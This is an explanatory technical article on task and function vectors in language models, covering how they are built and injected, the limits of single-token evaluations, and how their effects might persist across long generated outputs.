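# Whether Task Vectors Hold Up in Multi-Token and Long-Form Generation

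## What are task vectors, and how are they injected while a model writes?

A task vector is a list of numbers that can replace the worked examples in a language model's prompt. A researcher gives the model a few solved cases of a task, records part of its internal activity, and condenses the record into a vector. When the researcher later inserts that vector into the same model as it runs on a prompt without examples, the model often still performs the task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported this independently. Liu and colleagues soon followed with a related method for shifting style and tone.

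In most early tests, the model produced a single token, which is a word or part of one. Persistence is how far into a longer output, such as a paragraph, researchers can still measure the vector's intended effect. It depends on how the model produces text and where in that process researchers inject the vector.

### How a model produces text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (the prompt) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the simplest procedure, greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 such steps.

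Within a step, the model first turns each token into a vector. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters on which much of this research relies, the vector has 4,096 numbers. A stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J, then updates the vector at each position. The vector for one token position at one layer is a hidden state. Todd and colleagues write the update as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, mₗ is the output of a small network that processes each position separately, and aₗⱼ is the output of attention head j. Each layer adds to a running total called the residual stream, so adding a vector from outside is the same kind of operation the layers already perform.

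After the last layer, the model converts a hidden state h into probabilities. In the notation of Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, the probability of token u after prompt p is

P(u | p) = softmax(W·h)[u]

where W is a fixed matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. Only the hidden state at the last position enters this formula. Everything that earlier text contributes to the next token has to reach that position first.

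Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of which are vectors. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values. A position never draws on later text, so its key and value stay the same as the output grows. The software stores them in the key-value cache. At the next step, the model processes only the newest token and uses the cached keys and values for the earlier ones.

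### From examples to a vector

In-context learning (ICL) means performing a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Hendel and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt that pairs apple with red and lime with green, then ends in "Corn →", which the model continues with "Yellow". In the zero-shot setting, the model is given the query without any examples.

*In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (2024) describes how an attention head's computation differs with and without examples in the prompt. With examples, the head computes its keys and values at the final separator (the arrow in the corn prompt) over [X′; X], where X′ holds the hidden states of the examples and X those of the query and separator. In the zero-shot setting, X′ is missing, and a task vector has to make up for its absence.

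Replacing the examples in a prompt with a task vector saves considerable memory and time. In GPT-J, the cache stores a key and a value for each token at all 28 layers, or about 229,000 numbers per token, while a vector that replaces the whole set of examples can have 4,096. Kwon and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-8B took 0.224 seconds per query using ICL with about 30 examples, 0.022 seconds with zero-shot inference, and 0.024 seconds with a Hendel-style vector, after a one-time extraction of about 28 seconds.

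Why should a single vector be enough? Hendel and colleagues conjecture that the model's computation splits into two parts:

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The model T takes a set of examples S and a query x. Its first part, A, compresses the examples into a vector θ, and its second part, f, applies the rule in θ to the query without going back to the examples. If this holds, one can compute θ once and discard S.

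The idea that a single vector captures the task separately from the query holds only approximately, and less well in some models than in others. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic problems such as linear regression. Task vectors did emerge, but they were often weak and mixed with information about the query, and in deeper models the task information seemed to spread over several layers. Yang and colleagues therefore count a task vector as formed only if performance with the vector comes close to that of in-context learning and exceeds the zero-shot level.

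### Three ways to build the vector

For example, given the antonym prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", a capable model answers "slow". The aim of injecting a task vector is to get the same answer from the bare prompt "fast →".

**Copying a hidden state.** Hendel and colleagues take the vector from the last arrow. One difficulty is that the hidden state there already contains information about "fast", so they replace the real query with an unrelated dummy, such as "plum". They run the model on the examples plus "plum →" and copy the hidden state at the final arrow after layer L:

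θ = h_L(→), from the prompt [S, x′]

with x′ the dummy query. Then they run the model on "fast →" alone, stop at the same layer, and overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with θ. The remaining layers proceed as usual. Whatever the lower layers had computed at the arrow is gone, but the hidden states at "fast" are intact and attention can still fetch the word from there. To choose L, Hendel and colleagues try different layers on a development set and keep the best, which turns out to lie somewhere in the middle of the model. Later work varies the extraction. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), for instance, averages the hidden state over 100 prompts with 60 examples each, and patches in the average.

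**Summing attention heads.** Todd and colleagues look for the components that carry the task to the last position. They call their result a function vector, and it takes more work to build:

1. They run the model on 100 prompts for the task, each with ten examples, and average the output of every attention head at the last token. The average for head j in layer ℓ is āₗⱼ.
2. They prepare corrupted prompts, in which shuffled answers destroy the pattern (hot → short, tall → cold).
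3. While the model processes a corrupted prompt, they replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measure how far the probability of the correct answer rises. This rise is the head's causal indirect effect.
4. They average the effect over many tasks and keep the highest-ranking heads, a set they call 𝒜. In GPT-J they keep 10 heads out of 448, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 they keep 100 out of 5,120.
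5. They sum the task's average outputs over those heads: v = Σ āₗⱼ, for all heads in 𝒜.

The same ten heads are used for every task, but their average outputs differ by task. For antonyms, v is the sum of those heads' average outputs at the end of an antonym prompt. To inject it, Todd and colleagues add it to the hidden state at the last token of the new prompt, h′ₗ = hₗ + v, about a third of the way up the model (layer 9 in GPT-J). *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) applies the same method to one prompt at a time, without averaging over many, and also finds the strongest effect near one third of the depth.

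**Subtracting paired examples.** The in-context vector of Liu and colleagues starts from pairs of texts that differ in the property of interest, such as an informal and a formal version of one sentence. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, who reimplemented the method, describe its family as taking either the average or the principal direction of the differences in activations. In the averaging version, with k pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and y the desired member, the vector for layer ℓ is

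vₗ = (1/k) Σᵢ [hₗ(yᵢ) − hₗ(xᵢ)]

The principal-direction version keeps the one direction that accounts for most of the variation among the differences. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other largely cancels the content they share, which should leave the property. During generation, the vector is multiplied by an adjustable strength and added to the hidden states at every layer and token position.

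Antonyms have no natural "before" and "after" text, so Brumley and colleagues had to invent the undesired member of each pair for such tasks. They put the input word into a question-and-answer template twice, once with the right answer and once with a random string of one to five words. When they instead used Liu-style pairs to build vectors for capitalising words, the model did no better than without a vector. The random-string template restored much of the effect.

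### The antonym example in numbers

A toy model with two invented numbers per hidden state can show how the operations differ. Suppose that at the chosen layer the arrow in "fast →" has the hidden state (1, 0), and the arrow in another bare prompt, "early →", has (0, 1).

Suppose the vector copied from the antonym examples is θ = (2, 3). Overwriting turns both states into (2, 3), so the two queries no longer differ at that position. For a function vector, suppose two selected heads have average outputs (0, 1) and (1, 1), which sum to v = (1, 2). Adding v gives (2, 2) for "fast" and (1, 3) for "early", so the queries remain as far apart as before. For an in-context vector, suppose two pairs yield the differences (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). Adding this average at strength 0.5 moves the state at the arrow in "fast →" to (1.5, 0.5). It also shifts the hidden state at the word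 "fast" by (0.5, 0.5), because this method is not limited to the last position.

In each case, the upper layers then run as usual, and if the vector works, "slow" becomes the most likely next token. The model appends "slow" and begins its second step with a new token and a new hidden state. The experimenter must then decide whether to inject the vector again.

### Vectors with similar names

The task vectors discussed here are vectors in a model's activation space. They require no training of the model, and removing one leaves the model exactly as it was. Ilharco and colleagues had earlier introduced the term for the difference in weights between a model fine-tuned on a task and the original model. Adding this difference to a model changes the model's weights. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are overloading the term.

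A steering vector is any vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Many are computed without in-context examples. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) distinguishes activation engineering, which subtracts the activations for two contrasting prompts, from function, task and in-context vectors, which come from demonstrations. The distinction is less clear for in-context vectors, which also depend on contrasts. Researchers inject steering vectors in the same way whatever their origin, so experiments on one kind can be informative about another.

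Papers use these labels inconsistently. *Beyond Demonstrations* (2025) applies "in-context vector" to methods that use attention heads, including Todd and colleagues' method. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) uses "function vector" for both the Hendel and Todd kinds. Here, "task vector" is the general term, and the two narrower names have the meanings given in the recipes above.

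### Layer, operation and strength

Experiments on longer outputs differ in several settings at once, and a result for one combination need not hold for another.

The three recipes inject at different layers because a vector's effect depends on where it is added. Todd and colleagues found that a function vector has almost no effect when they add it near the top of the model. They infer that the vector triggers computation in the layers above it and does not contain the answer. Kwon and colleagues inject after the last layer, but they compute a different vector for each query, using a fitted matrix that predicts from the zero-shot hidden state how the examples would have changed that state. When they tried one constant vector in the same place, accuracy fell below the zero-shot level. This fits the explanation by Todd and colleagues, because the vector has to contain the answer when no layers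 are left to apply a rule, and the answer varies with the query.

The number of layers also matters. Brumley and colleagues found that in-context vectors steer less well when injected into only a few middle layers. But with function vectors, the text loses fluency once the same vector is injected into more than two layers.

Yanaka and Yamamoto compared overwriting and adding on tasks about negated sentences, using GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B. Hendel-style vectors, which overwrite the hidden state, tended to do better at late layers than function vectors, which are added to it. The researchers suggest that overwriting can erase what earlier layers computed, while adding leaves it in place. Their experiment cannot settle whether this explains the difference, because the two kinds of vector also differ in content.

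The hidden state at each new position encodes the token the model has just produced. Overwriting that state at every step of a long output would remove this information before it reached the upper layers. Adding the task vector to the state avoids this, and all the schedules below assume the vector is added.

Strength is the number α by which the experimenter multiplies the vector before adding it: h′ = h + α·v. Zero means no intervention, and a negative value reverses the vector's direction. Too high a value causes degeneration, in which the output collapses into repetition, broken sentences or nonsense. Researchers routinely tune α for each task when they use in-context vectors. Practice varies more for function vectors. Todd and colleagues add theirs unscaled (α = 1), and Brumley and colleagues got incoherent text at other strengths, but *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* includes a scaling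 factor in its procedure.

### Position and schedule

Injecting a vector at the last prompt token is the same as injecting it at the first step of generation, because the model predicts the first output token from the hidden state at the last prompt token. It predicts the second output token from the hidden state at the first output token, and so on. A schedule assigns an injection strength αᵢ to each step i of an output of M tokens. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) compares three basic schedules, called Start, Fixed and Dim.

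| Schedule | Name in Scalena and colleagues | Strength at step i | Five tokens, initial strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-step injection | Start | α at i = 1, then 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every-step injection | Fixed | α throughout | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Decreasing strength | Dim | α·(1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1)) | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 |

They devised the decreasing schedule because they worried about keeping the vector at full strength throughout. As an output grows, the tokens already written in the desired style or language increasingly push the model to continue in the same way, so a constant vector may do more harm than good. Their own proposal, Dynamic Activation Composition, sets the strength anew at each step, according to how much the vector would shift the next-token probabilities.

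"Fixed" here means that the injection strength stays constant, while the vector changes at each step. Scalena and colleagues use pairs of prompts with four in-context examples each, where one prompt shows the desired property and the other its opposite. They subtract the activations for one from those for the other and average over 30 pairs. They repeat this for every generation step, with the tokens generated so far included in the prompt, and add the resulting vector Δᵢ to the output of every attention head in every layer. Every-step injection of a function vector instead adds the same vector each time. A good result for the first procedure is therefore weaker evidence for the second than one might assume from the shared label.

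Injecting a vector at every generation step covers fewer positions than injecting it at every position in the text. Brumley and colleagues apply the in-context vector to the prompt as well, so it shifts the prompt's hidden states, including the query's, before the model produces any output.

None of the recipes requires a particular injection schedule. Scalena and colleagues cite Todd and colleagues as an example of first-step injection, which is accurate for Todd and colleagues' main tests. Those tests end after one prediction, so they check only the first token of a longer answer (a first-token score). In another test, Todd and colleagues placed query words in ordinary sentences, let GPT-J generate five tokens, and added the function vector at the last prompt token and at every later prediction. Yanaka and Yamamoto used the same schedule for answers longer than one token.

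## What do single-token tests show, and what do they leave unmeasured?

Nearly all the early evidence for task vectors, and much of the recent evidence, comes from measuring accuracy on one-token answers. How well these results predict performance on paragraph-length output depends on what researchers counted as correct, and their criteria differ more than the headline figures indicate.

### The founding evaluations

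Hendel and colleagues assembled 18 tasks in four groups: algorithmic (give the next letter of the alphabet), translation between English and French or Spanish, linguistic (put a verb into the past tense) and factual (name a country's capital). For simplicity, they kept only single-token answers. They ran seven open models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, under three conditions: examples in the prompt, the bare query, and the bare query with the copied hidden state (the task vector). The task vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy achieved with examples in the prompt, while the bare query reached only 10–20%.

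Results vary widely by task. On past tenses, LLaMA-13B scored 1.00 with the vector and 0.98 with examples. On English-to-Spanish translation, the smallest model, Pythia-2.8B, scored 0.26 with the vector and 0.76 with examples. On naming the first item in a list, LLaMA-30B scored 0.98 with the vector, but it also scored 0.96 on the query alone, so the result is little evidence that the vector helped.

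In another experiment, Hendel and colleagues injected the vector for one task into a prompt that contained examples of a different one. When the examples showed past tenses and the vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form in 95% of cases. The figures for two other pairs of tasks were 77% and 78%. These results suggest that a vector can override contrary text in the prompt at the position that predicts the answer. The experiment does not show whether a vector could override several sentences that the model has already written, and they list multi-token outputs and arithmetic reasoning among the limitations of their work.

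Todd and colleagues built more than 40 tasks and concentrated on six: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. Adding the function vector raised average zero-shot accuracy on these six from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. When the prompt contained examples with shuffled answers, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8%. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2. These percentages cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of ICL's success the vector recovers. Including the other queries changed the results little.

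Scoring only the first token of an answer made no difference for antonyms, because Todd and colleagues had removed all words longer than one token from that list. It can matter for capitals. The capital of Costa Rica is San José and the capital of El Salvador is San Salvador. If the tokenizer splits off "San", a model that answers "San Salvador" to both is marked correct on both.

A vector could also achieve high accuracy on one token merely by making a set of typical answers more likely, such as the names of capital cities. To check, Todd and colleagues converted each vector into token probabilities, constructed a second vector that matched the top 100 tokens, and injected that instead. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms and from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals. Favouring likely words was therefore enough for fairly high accuracy on capitals, but on most tasks the original vector worked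 clearly better. The difference would matter in long outputs, where a vector that only favoured certain words would tend to make the model repeat them.

### The founding tests on ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues' sentence-completion test, which added the vector at every step, was the closest either founding paper came to testing longer text. They counted a completion as a success if the right word appeared in the next five tokens, or ten for capitals. GPT-J completed the frame *The word "x", means* with the opposite of x in 1.5% of cases without a vector and 55.2% with the antonym vector. Across five such frames, the antonym vector succeeded in 46–68% of cases, the capitalisation vector in 76–98% and the English–French vector in 19–51%. Even in the frame that introduces a synonym, the antonym vector produced the opposite about half the time.

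The printed samples reveal more about longer outputs than the percentages do. With the English–French vector, GPT-J translated "link" as "lien" and then continued in French. With the English–Spanish vector, some samples switched language in mid-clause. With the vector for capitals, the model recommended Rome to people visiting Italy, then called it the largest city in the world. A sample about Saint Lucia correctly named Castries as the capital, but ended by saying twice in a row that it is a very beautiful city. Both capital samples satisfy the scoring rule because they name the capital within ten tokens.

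We can't attribute all of this to the vector, because GPT-J is an old model whose phrasing can be repetitive without any intervention. In one unsteered sample, about Grenada, the narrator "was struck" by the island's beauty and "also struck" by its colonial history, and a third sentence begins with "I was also". Measuring the vector's contribution would require counting repetitions in many outputs with and without it. The steered samples also can't show how long the effect of a single injection lasts, because the vector was present at every step.

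### Newer figures for short answers

Later researchers have often kept the one-token format. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, counts a prediction as correct if the next word matches the expected answer, and reports the accuracy of the best layer.

Kwon and colleagues compared existing methods on eight text-classification datasets, such as news stories to sort by topic and film reviews to sort by sentiment, with about 30 examples each. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged 63.5% zero-shot, 66.8% with function vectors, 70.8% with Hendel-style vectors and 82.7% with ICL. (Their own method reached 75.5%.)

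The impression these figures give depends on the yardstick. The Hendel-style vector reaches 86% of the accuracy of ICL, which sounds like the 80–90% of the founding paper. But here the model reaches 77% of ICL accuracy with no vector at all. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between zero-shot and ICL that the vector closes:

(70.8 − 63.5) / (82.7 − 63.5) = 7.3 / 19.2 ≈ 38%

For function vectors the share is about 17%. In LLaMA-2-13B, the Hendel-style vector closed 43% of the gap and the function vector only 4%.

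Two scoring rules lie behind these accuracies. Kwon and colleagues score a label of several tokens by its first token, as the founding work did. They also restrict the comparison to the permitted labels, a set C:

P(c | p; C) = P(c | p) / Σ P(c′ | p), summed over all c′ in C

Suppose that, after a news story about football, the model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.03, the other three labels a total of 0.02, and all remaining tokens 0.95. Restricted to the four labels, the probability of "Sports" is 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.60, so the prediction counts as correct. In free generation, the model would probably write something else.

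Adding a vector can make a model rank the correct answer above the other possible answers without making the model generate it. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) tests a learned context vector and a learned readout vector on VQAv2 and OK-VQA, two sets of questions about images. Adding the context vector alone increased the share of prompts on which the correct answer ranked first among the task's possible answers by 10 and 14 percentage points. Yet the model generated the correct first token on only 0.3% and 10.5% of prompts, because its most probable next token was usually not an answer. Most of the improvement appeared in the generated output only when the readout vector was added too. These vectors are trained and the tasks include images, so the numbers may not apply to Hendel-style vectors, but the same difference between ranking an answer and generating it does.

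*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) checked the founding results more broadly, testing up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 word-pair tasks. It took the most probable token as the answer and divided the accuracy with the vector by the accuracy with five examples. The table gives the percentage of model–task combinations that passed each level of that ratio.

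| Method | Above 50% of five-example accuracy | Above 75% | Above 90% | Above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Hendel-style vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

For the middle row, they varied the number of attention heads from 2 to 1,024 and the strength from 0.5 to 64, tried every layer, and kept the best result. That row is an optimistic estimate because they chose the best of so many settings using only 50 test words per task. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations failed to reach half the accuracy of ICL. Function vectors did worst on translation out of English. For capitals in one Mistral model, the function vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, far more than the ten that Todd and colleagues used in GPT-J. Hendel-style vectors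 were more dependable in larger models and worked reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters.

A long-output experiment on a single model can fail because the vector doesn't work in that model even on the first token. To measure persistence, an experimenter has to show that the vector affects the first token before testing whether the effect fades over later ones.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The vectors are the difference between average hidden states with and without demonstrations. Nadaf calls them function vectors, although they are not sums of attention-head outputs. On most tasks, a response counted as correct if the expected word appeared within the first three to five new tokens.

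With the best setting for each task, accuracy was 82–98% on past tenses and 85–100% on plurals. Accuracy on other tasks depended heavily on the model. Base Llama scored 8.5% at naming the category a word belongs to, while base Gemma scored 90.2%. Accuracy at spelling a word backwards never exceeded 40%. On average across tasks, the vectors raised zero-shot accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model.

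Nadaf's prompts are easier than those in the founding tests because every template names the task, as in "The opposite of {X} is". Zero-shot accuracy also correlated with steered accuracy (0.72 to 0.87), and Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. The scoring rule may inflate accuracy on the task of giving a word's first letter. If any occurrence of the expected string counts, a model can succeed by writing an unrelated word that contains the letter.

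Nadaf used the templates for a test closer to real use, checking whether a vector from one phrasing works in another. It usually did. In the base version of Llama, the antonym vector scored 73.8% in its own template and 74.4% in others, though English-to-Spanish translation fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. This tolerance of different prompts is encouraging for longer text, where the context changes with each token, but a half-finished paragraph differs more from the original prompt than a rephrased question does.

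### What a correct first token leaves open

The probability of an answer with M tokens is a product. For a query x, a vector v and an answer y₁ … y_M,

P(y₁ … y_M | x, v) = P(y₁ | x, v) · P(y₂ | x, v, y₁) · … · P(y_M | x, v, y₁ … y_M₋₁)

A first-token score covers only the first token's probability. If that probability were 1 and each of the other 19 tokens in a 20-token answer had a probability of 0.95 given the tokens before it, the model would produce that exact answer with a probability of 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. This calculation is too strict as a measure of quality because most prose has many acceptable wordings, but it shows how little the first token's probability constrains the rest.

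In practice the factors are not independent. A correct beginning can make the rest easy. After "San Jos", for example, a competent model can write "é" with little help from a vector. But an output can still go wrong after a correct beginning. Scalena and colleagues report one that began correctly in Italian and continued in English.

The first token of an answer may be only a word fragment or a piece of formatting. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt that mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model favoured "sa", the beginning of the French *salé*. A function vector from English antonym examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. An antonym vector from French examples promoted "su" and "dou", which can begin *sucré* and *doux*, French words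 for "sweet". An antonym vector from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

Opiełka and colleagues measured these effects at the next token. A first-token score would count the bracket as an error whether the model went on to choose the right option, choose a wrong one or write a parenthetical remark. It would also penalise a model that answers "The opposite is sweet". The score can therefore underrate a vector as well as overrate it.

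Work on multiple-choice questions, without any vectors, suggests that such mismatches are common in instruction-tuned models. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the answers that models wrote out and found large mismatches. For example, a model may rank option C first and then decline to answer. In *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers were more stable than first-token choices when the researchers altered the questions. The two were about equally stable only for Mistral, the one tested model in which they agreed.

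There is more direct evidence for long answers. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which the researchers forced a model to begin its solution with each of its twenty most probable first tokens in turn, then let it continue freely. The instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave the most probable token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003, yet the share of correct solutions stayed nearly the same. The first token mattered more in the base version, where the share fell from 70.0% with the most probable token to 55.3% with the twentieth.

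A vector that changes only the opening of a solution may therefore do little for the result, at least in instruction-tuned models. The original experiments used base models, where a good opening may help more. If so, their figures should be applied to current assistants with caution, although this experiment did not involve injecting a task vector.

Some tasks have no meaningful first-token score. One of Nadaf's 12 tasks requires the model to rewrite a sentence with the opposite sentiment, and both positive and negative sentences can begin with almost any word. Nadaf calls first-token accuracy uninformative for this task, so the test allows the model ten tokens and classifies the polarity of the output. Formality and politeness tasks have the same problem, as does summarization, because good and bad summaries can both begin with "The".

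Short tests also don't show when a model would stop generating. In several antonym samples from Todd and colleagues, GPT-J gave the opposite word, started a new paragraph and began the same sentence frame again. This is harmless in a five-token test, but in an application without a length limit, the user would keep receiving unrequested text after the answer.

### Measures for a whole output

The simplest way to assess a longer text is to run a classifier over all of it. A formality classifier, for example, returns the probability that a text is formal, and researchers report the average probability or the share of outputs above a threshold. This works best for surface properties. A classifier that receives only the output, without the prompt, can give a high score to a formal text on the wrong subject. Nonsense may also pass a toxicity test, since a classifier is unlikely to label broken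 words as toxic.

A judge, either a person or a second language model with written criteria, can assess whether the output performs the task, keeps the intended meaning and remains coherent. The scores are harder to reproduce because they depend on the judge and the wording of the criteria. Scoring each quality separately is better than giving one overall grade, which could stay the same while style improves and accuracy declines.

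Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/M) · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

Four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens. A sharp rise in perplexity after injection can indicate broken text, but some increase is acceptable because text in an unusual style is less predictable even when well written. The probabilities should come from the model without the vector, or from another model, because the steered model may assign high probability to its peculiar output.

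Low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality, because loops are easy to predict. If each token in a loop has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1, far lower than that of ordinary prose. Researchers therefore need a separate degeneration rate, the share of outputs that meet a fixed definition of collapse. That definition often includes the proportion of repeated word sequences. The last two sentences of the Saint Lucia sample contain ten three-word sequences, of which only six are distinct, so 40% are repetitions. A threshold on this proportion catches loops but misses fluent nonsense and half-finished words, which a judge or a perplexity limit is better at detecting.

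One can study stopping by recording how many outputs end on their own before the length limit and comparing their lengths with those of normal answers. This also helps avoid misreading the other measures, because a vector that makes the model stop after six words might score very well on style and show almost no repetition.

Researchers can't tell from any of these measures where in the text the effect weakens. To find out, they have to score the output by position, either in fixed windows (tokens 1–50, 51–100 and so on) or in equal fractions of each text. Fixed windows are better for measuring how many tokens an effect lasts, but short outputs drop out of the later windows. If 60 of 100 outputs end before token 150, the score at token 150 describes only the other 40. Fractions keep all the outputs, but they group the end of a 40-token reply with the end of a 400-token one.

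A more detailed comparison uses probabilities. Kwon and colleagues measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with examples and its predictions with a vector. The divergence is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In their classification experiments, a smaller divergence usually went with higher accuracy. They compute it for one token, over the permitted labels, but the chain rule extends the idea to a whole text:

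D(P_ICL ‖ P_v) = Σᵢ E[D(P_ICL(· | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ‖ P_v(· | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))]

The average E runs over texts that the model writes with the examples in its prompt. Each term measures how far the vector is from reproducing the examples' effect at token i. Small terms late in the text may not be due to the vector, because after 100 formal words almost any model will continue formally, with or without a vector.

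### Two vectors with the same average

Suppose a researcher tests two formality vectors, A and B. She divides every output into quarters, and a classifier marks each quarter as formal or informal. A vector's score for each quarter is the share of its outputs marked formal in that quarter.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
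| Vector B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two vectors have the same average score, but a test of only the opening would favor A by 25 percentage points, and a test of only the ending would favor B by the same margin. A might well be the better choice for one-line replies. B is the safer choice for a report, although three in ten of its outputs are informal even at the start.

The scores also need a comparison with the model's default behaviour, measured with the same prompts and decoding settings but no vector. If 40% of unsteered outputs are formal in every quarter, subtracting 0.40 from each score gives the vector's effect. A's effect falls from 0.55 in the first quarter to 0.40, 0.20 and then 0.05, an eleventh of its initial size, while B's stays at 0.30.

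But the default may change over the text as well. Unsteered replies could begin with polite formulas and become chattier, with scores of 0.75, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.25. The same measurements then lead to a different result:

| Effect above the changing default | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
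| Vector B | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

A now has a constant effect, and its scores fall only because of the model's ordinary drift. B makes the opening slightly less formal than it would otherwise be and has its largest effect at the end. Without a matching baseline, position-by-position scores can't show whether the vector's effect is fading or the model is drifting as it normally would.

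A score for a group of outputs can hide how individual outputs change. A last-quarter score of 0.45 may mean that 45 outputs in 100 stayed formal throughout while the rest changed for good, or that most outputs moved back and forth between registers. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to follow each output separately and note where it first loses the property and whether it recovers.

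## How can a vector injected at one position affect tokens generated much later?

A vector injected only at the last prompt token directly changes the hidden states at one position in a sequence that may grow to several hundred. It can still affect later tokens in two ways. First, the altered position stays in the key-value cache, and attention at later positions reads it, though a growing context can weaken this effect. Second, the vector changes the opening words of the output, and the model continues in keeping with what it has already written. This works only if those words reveal the task.

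### The cache route

Suppose a researcher adds a formality vector to GPT-J at the last prompt token, about a third of the way up the stack. The layers below have already computed their keys and values for this position, and the injection leaves them as they were. Every layer above receives an altered hidden state and computes its key and value from that:

key = W_K(h + δ), value = W_V(h + δ)

Here h is the hidden state without the injection, δ is the shift that the injection has produced by that layer, and W_K and W_V are fixed matrices. The software caches the results for the rest of the output.

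At the next step, attention heads in the upper layers can attend to the altered position, so the vector also affects the new token's keys and values in the layers above. A much later token can then be affected through attention to the original position or to any token in between.

The shift δ can vary from token to token, so it is not simply a copy of the vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one layer above the injection, the shifts pointed in nearly the same direction for every token (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their average, where 1 means identical directions). In higher layers the directions varied more, though the similarity stayed above 0.3.

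One can also edit the cache directly instead of the hidden states. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that changes the cached keys and values at one position, once, after the model has processed the prompt. This edit can affect later computation only through attention.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) traced this reading process in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At one written token, the researchers flipped the model's internal representation of this bit but left the printed text unchanged. The model then computed the next state from the flipped bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Edits of the same kind in random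 directions had this effect in about 2% of cases.

In the version with 80%, blocking the single attention connection from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next state removed 94% of the effect. In the other version, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect. Training had rewarded these models for using the written states this way, so an ordinary model may read an altered position less reliably.

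### The text route

Suppose the formality vector makes the model begin a reply with "Dear" instead of "Hey". From then on, "Dear" is an ordinary input token. If a researcher erased every trace of the vector from the cache and kept only the prompt and this word, the model would probably still continue formally, because texts that begin with "Dear" are usually formal. Each formal sentence then makes another more likely, so the vector's influence through the generated text can grow as the output gets longer.

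The generated text also carries the vector's effect to lower layers that the cached alteration cannot reach. Within the model, information moves up through the layers and forward to later positions, but never back down. An alteration made a third of the way up can therefore affect the lower layers at later positions only through a generated token, which is fed back in at the bottom.

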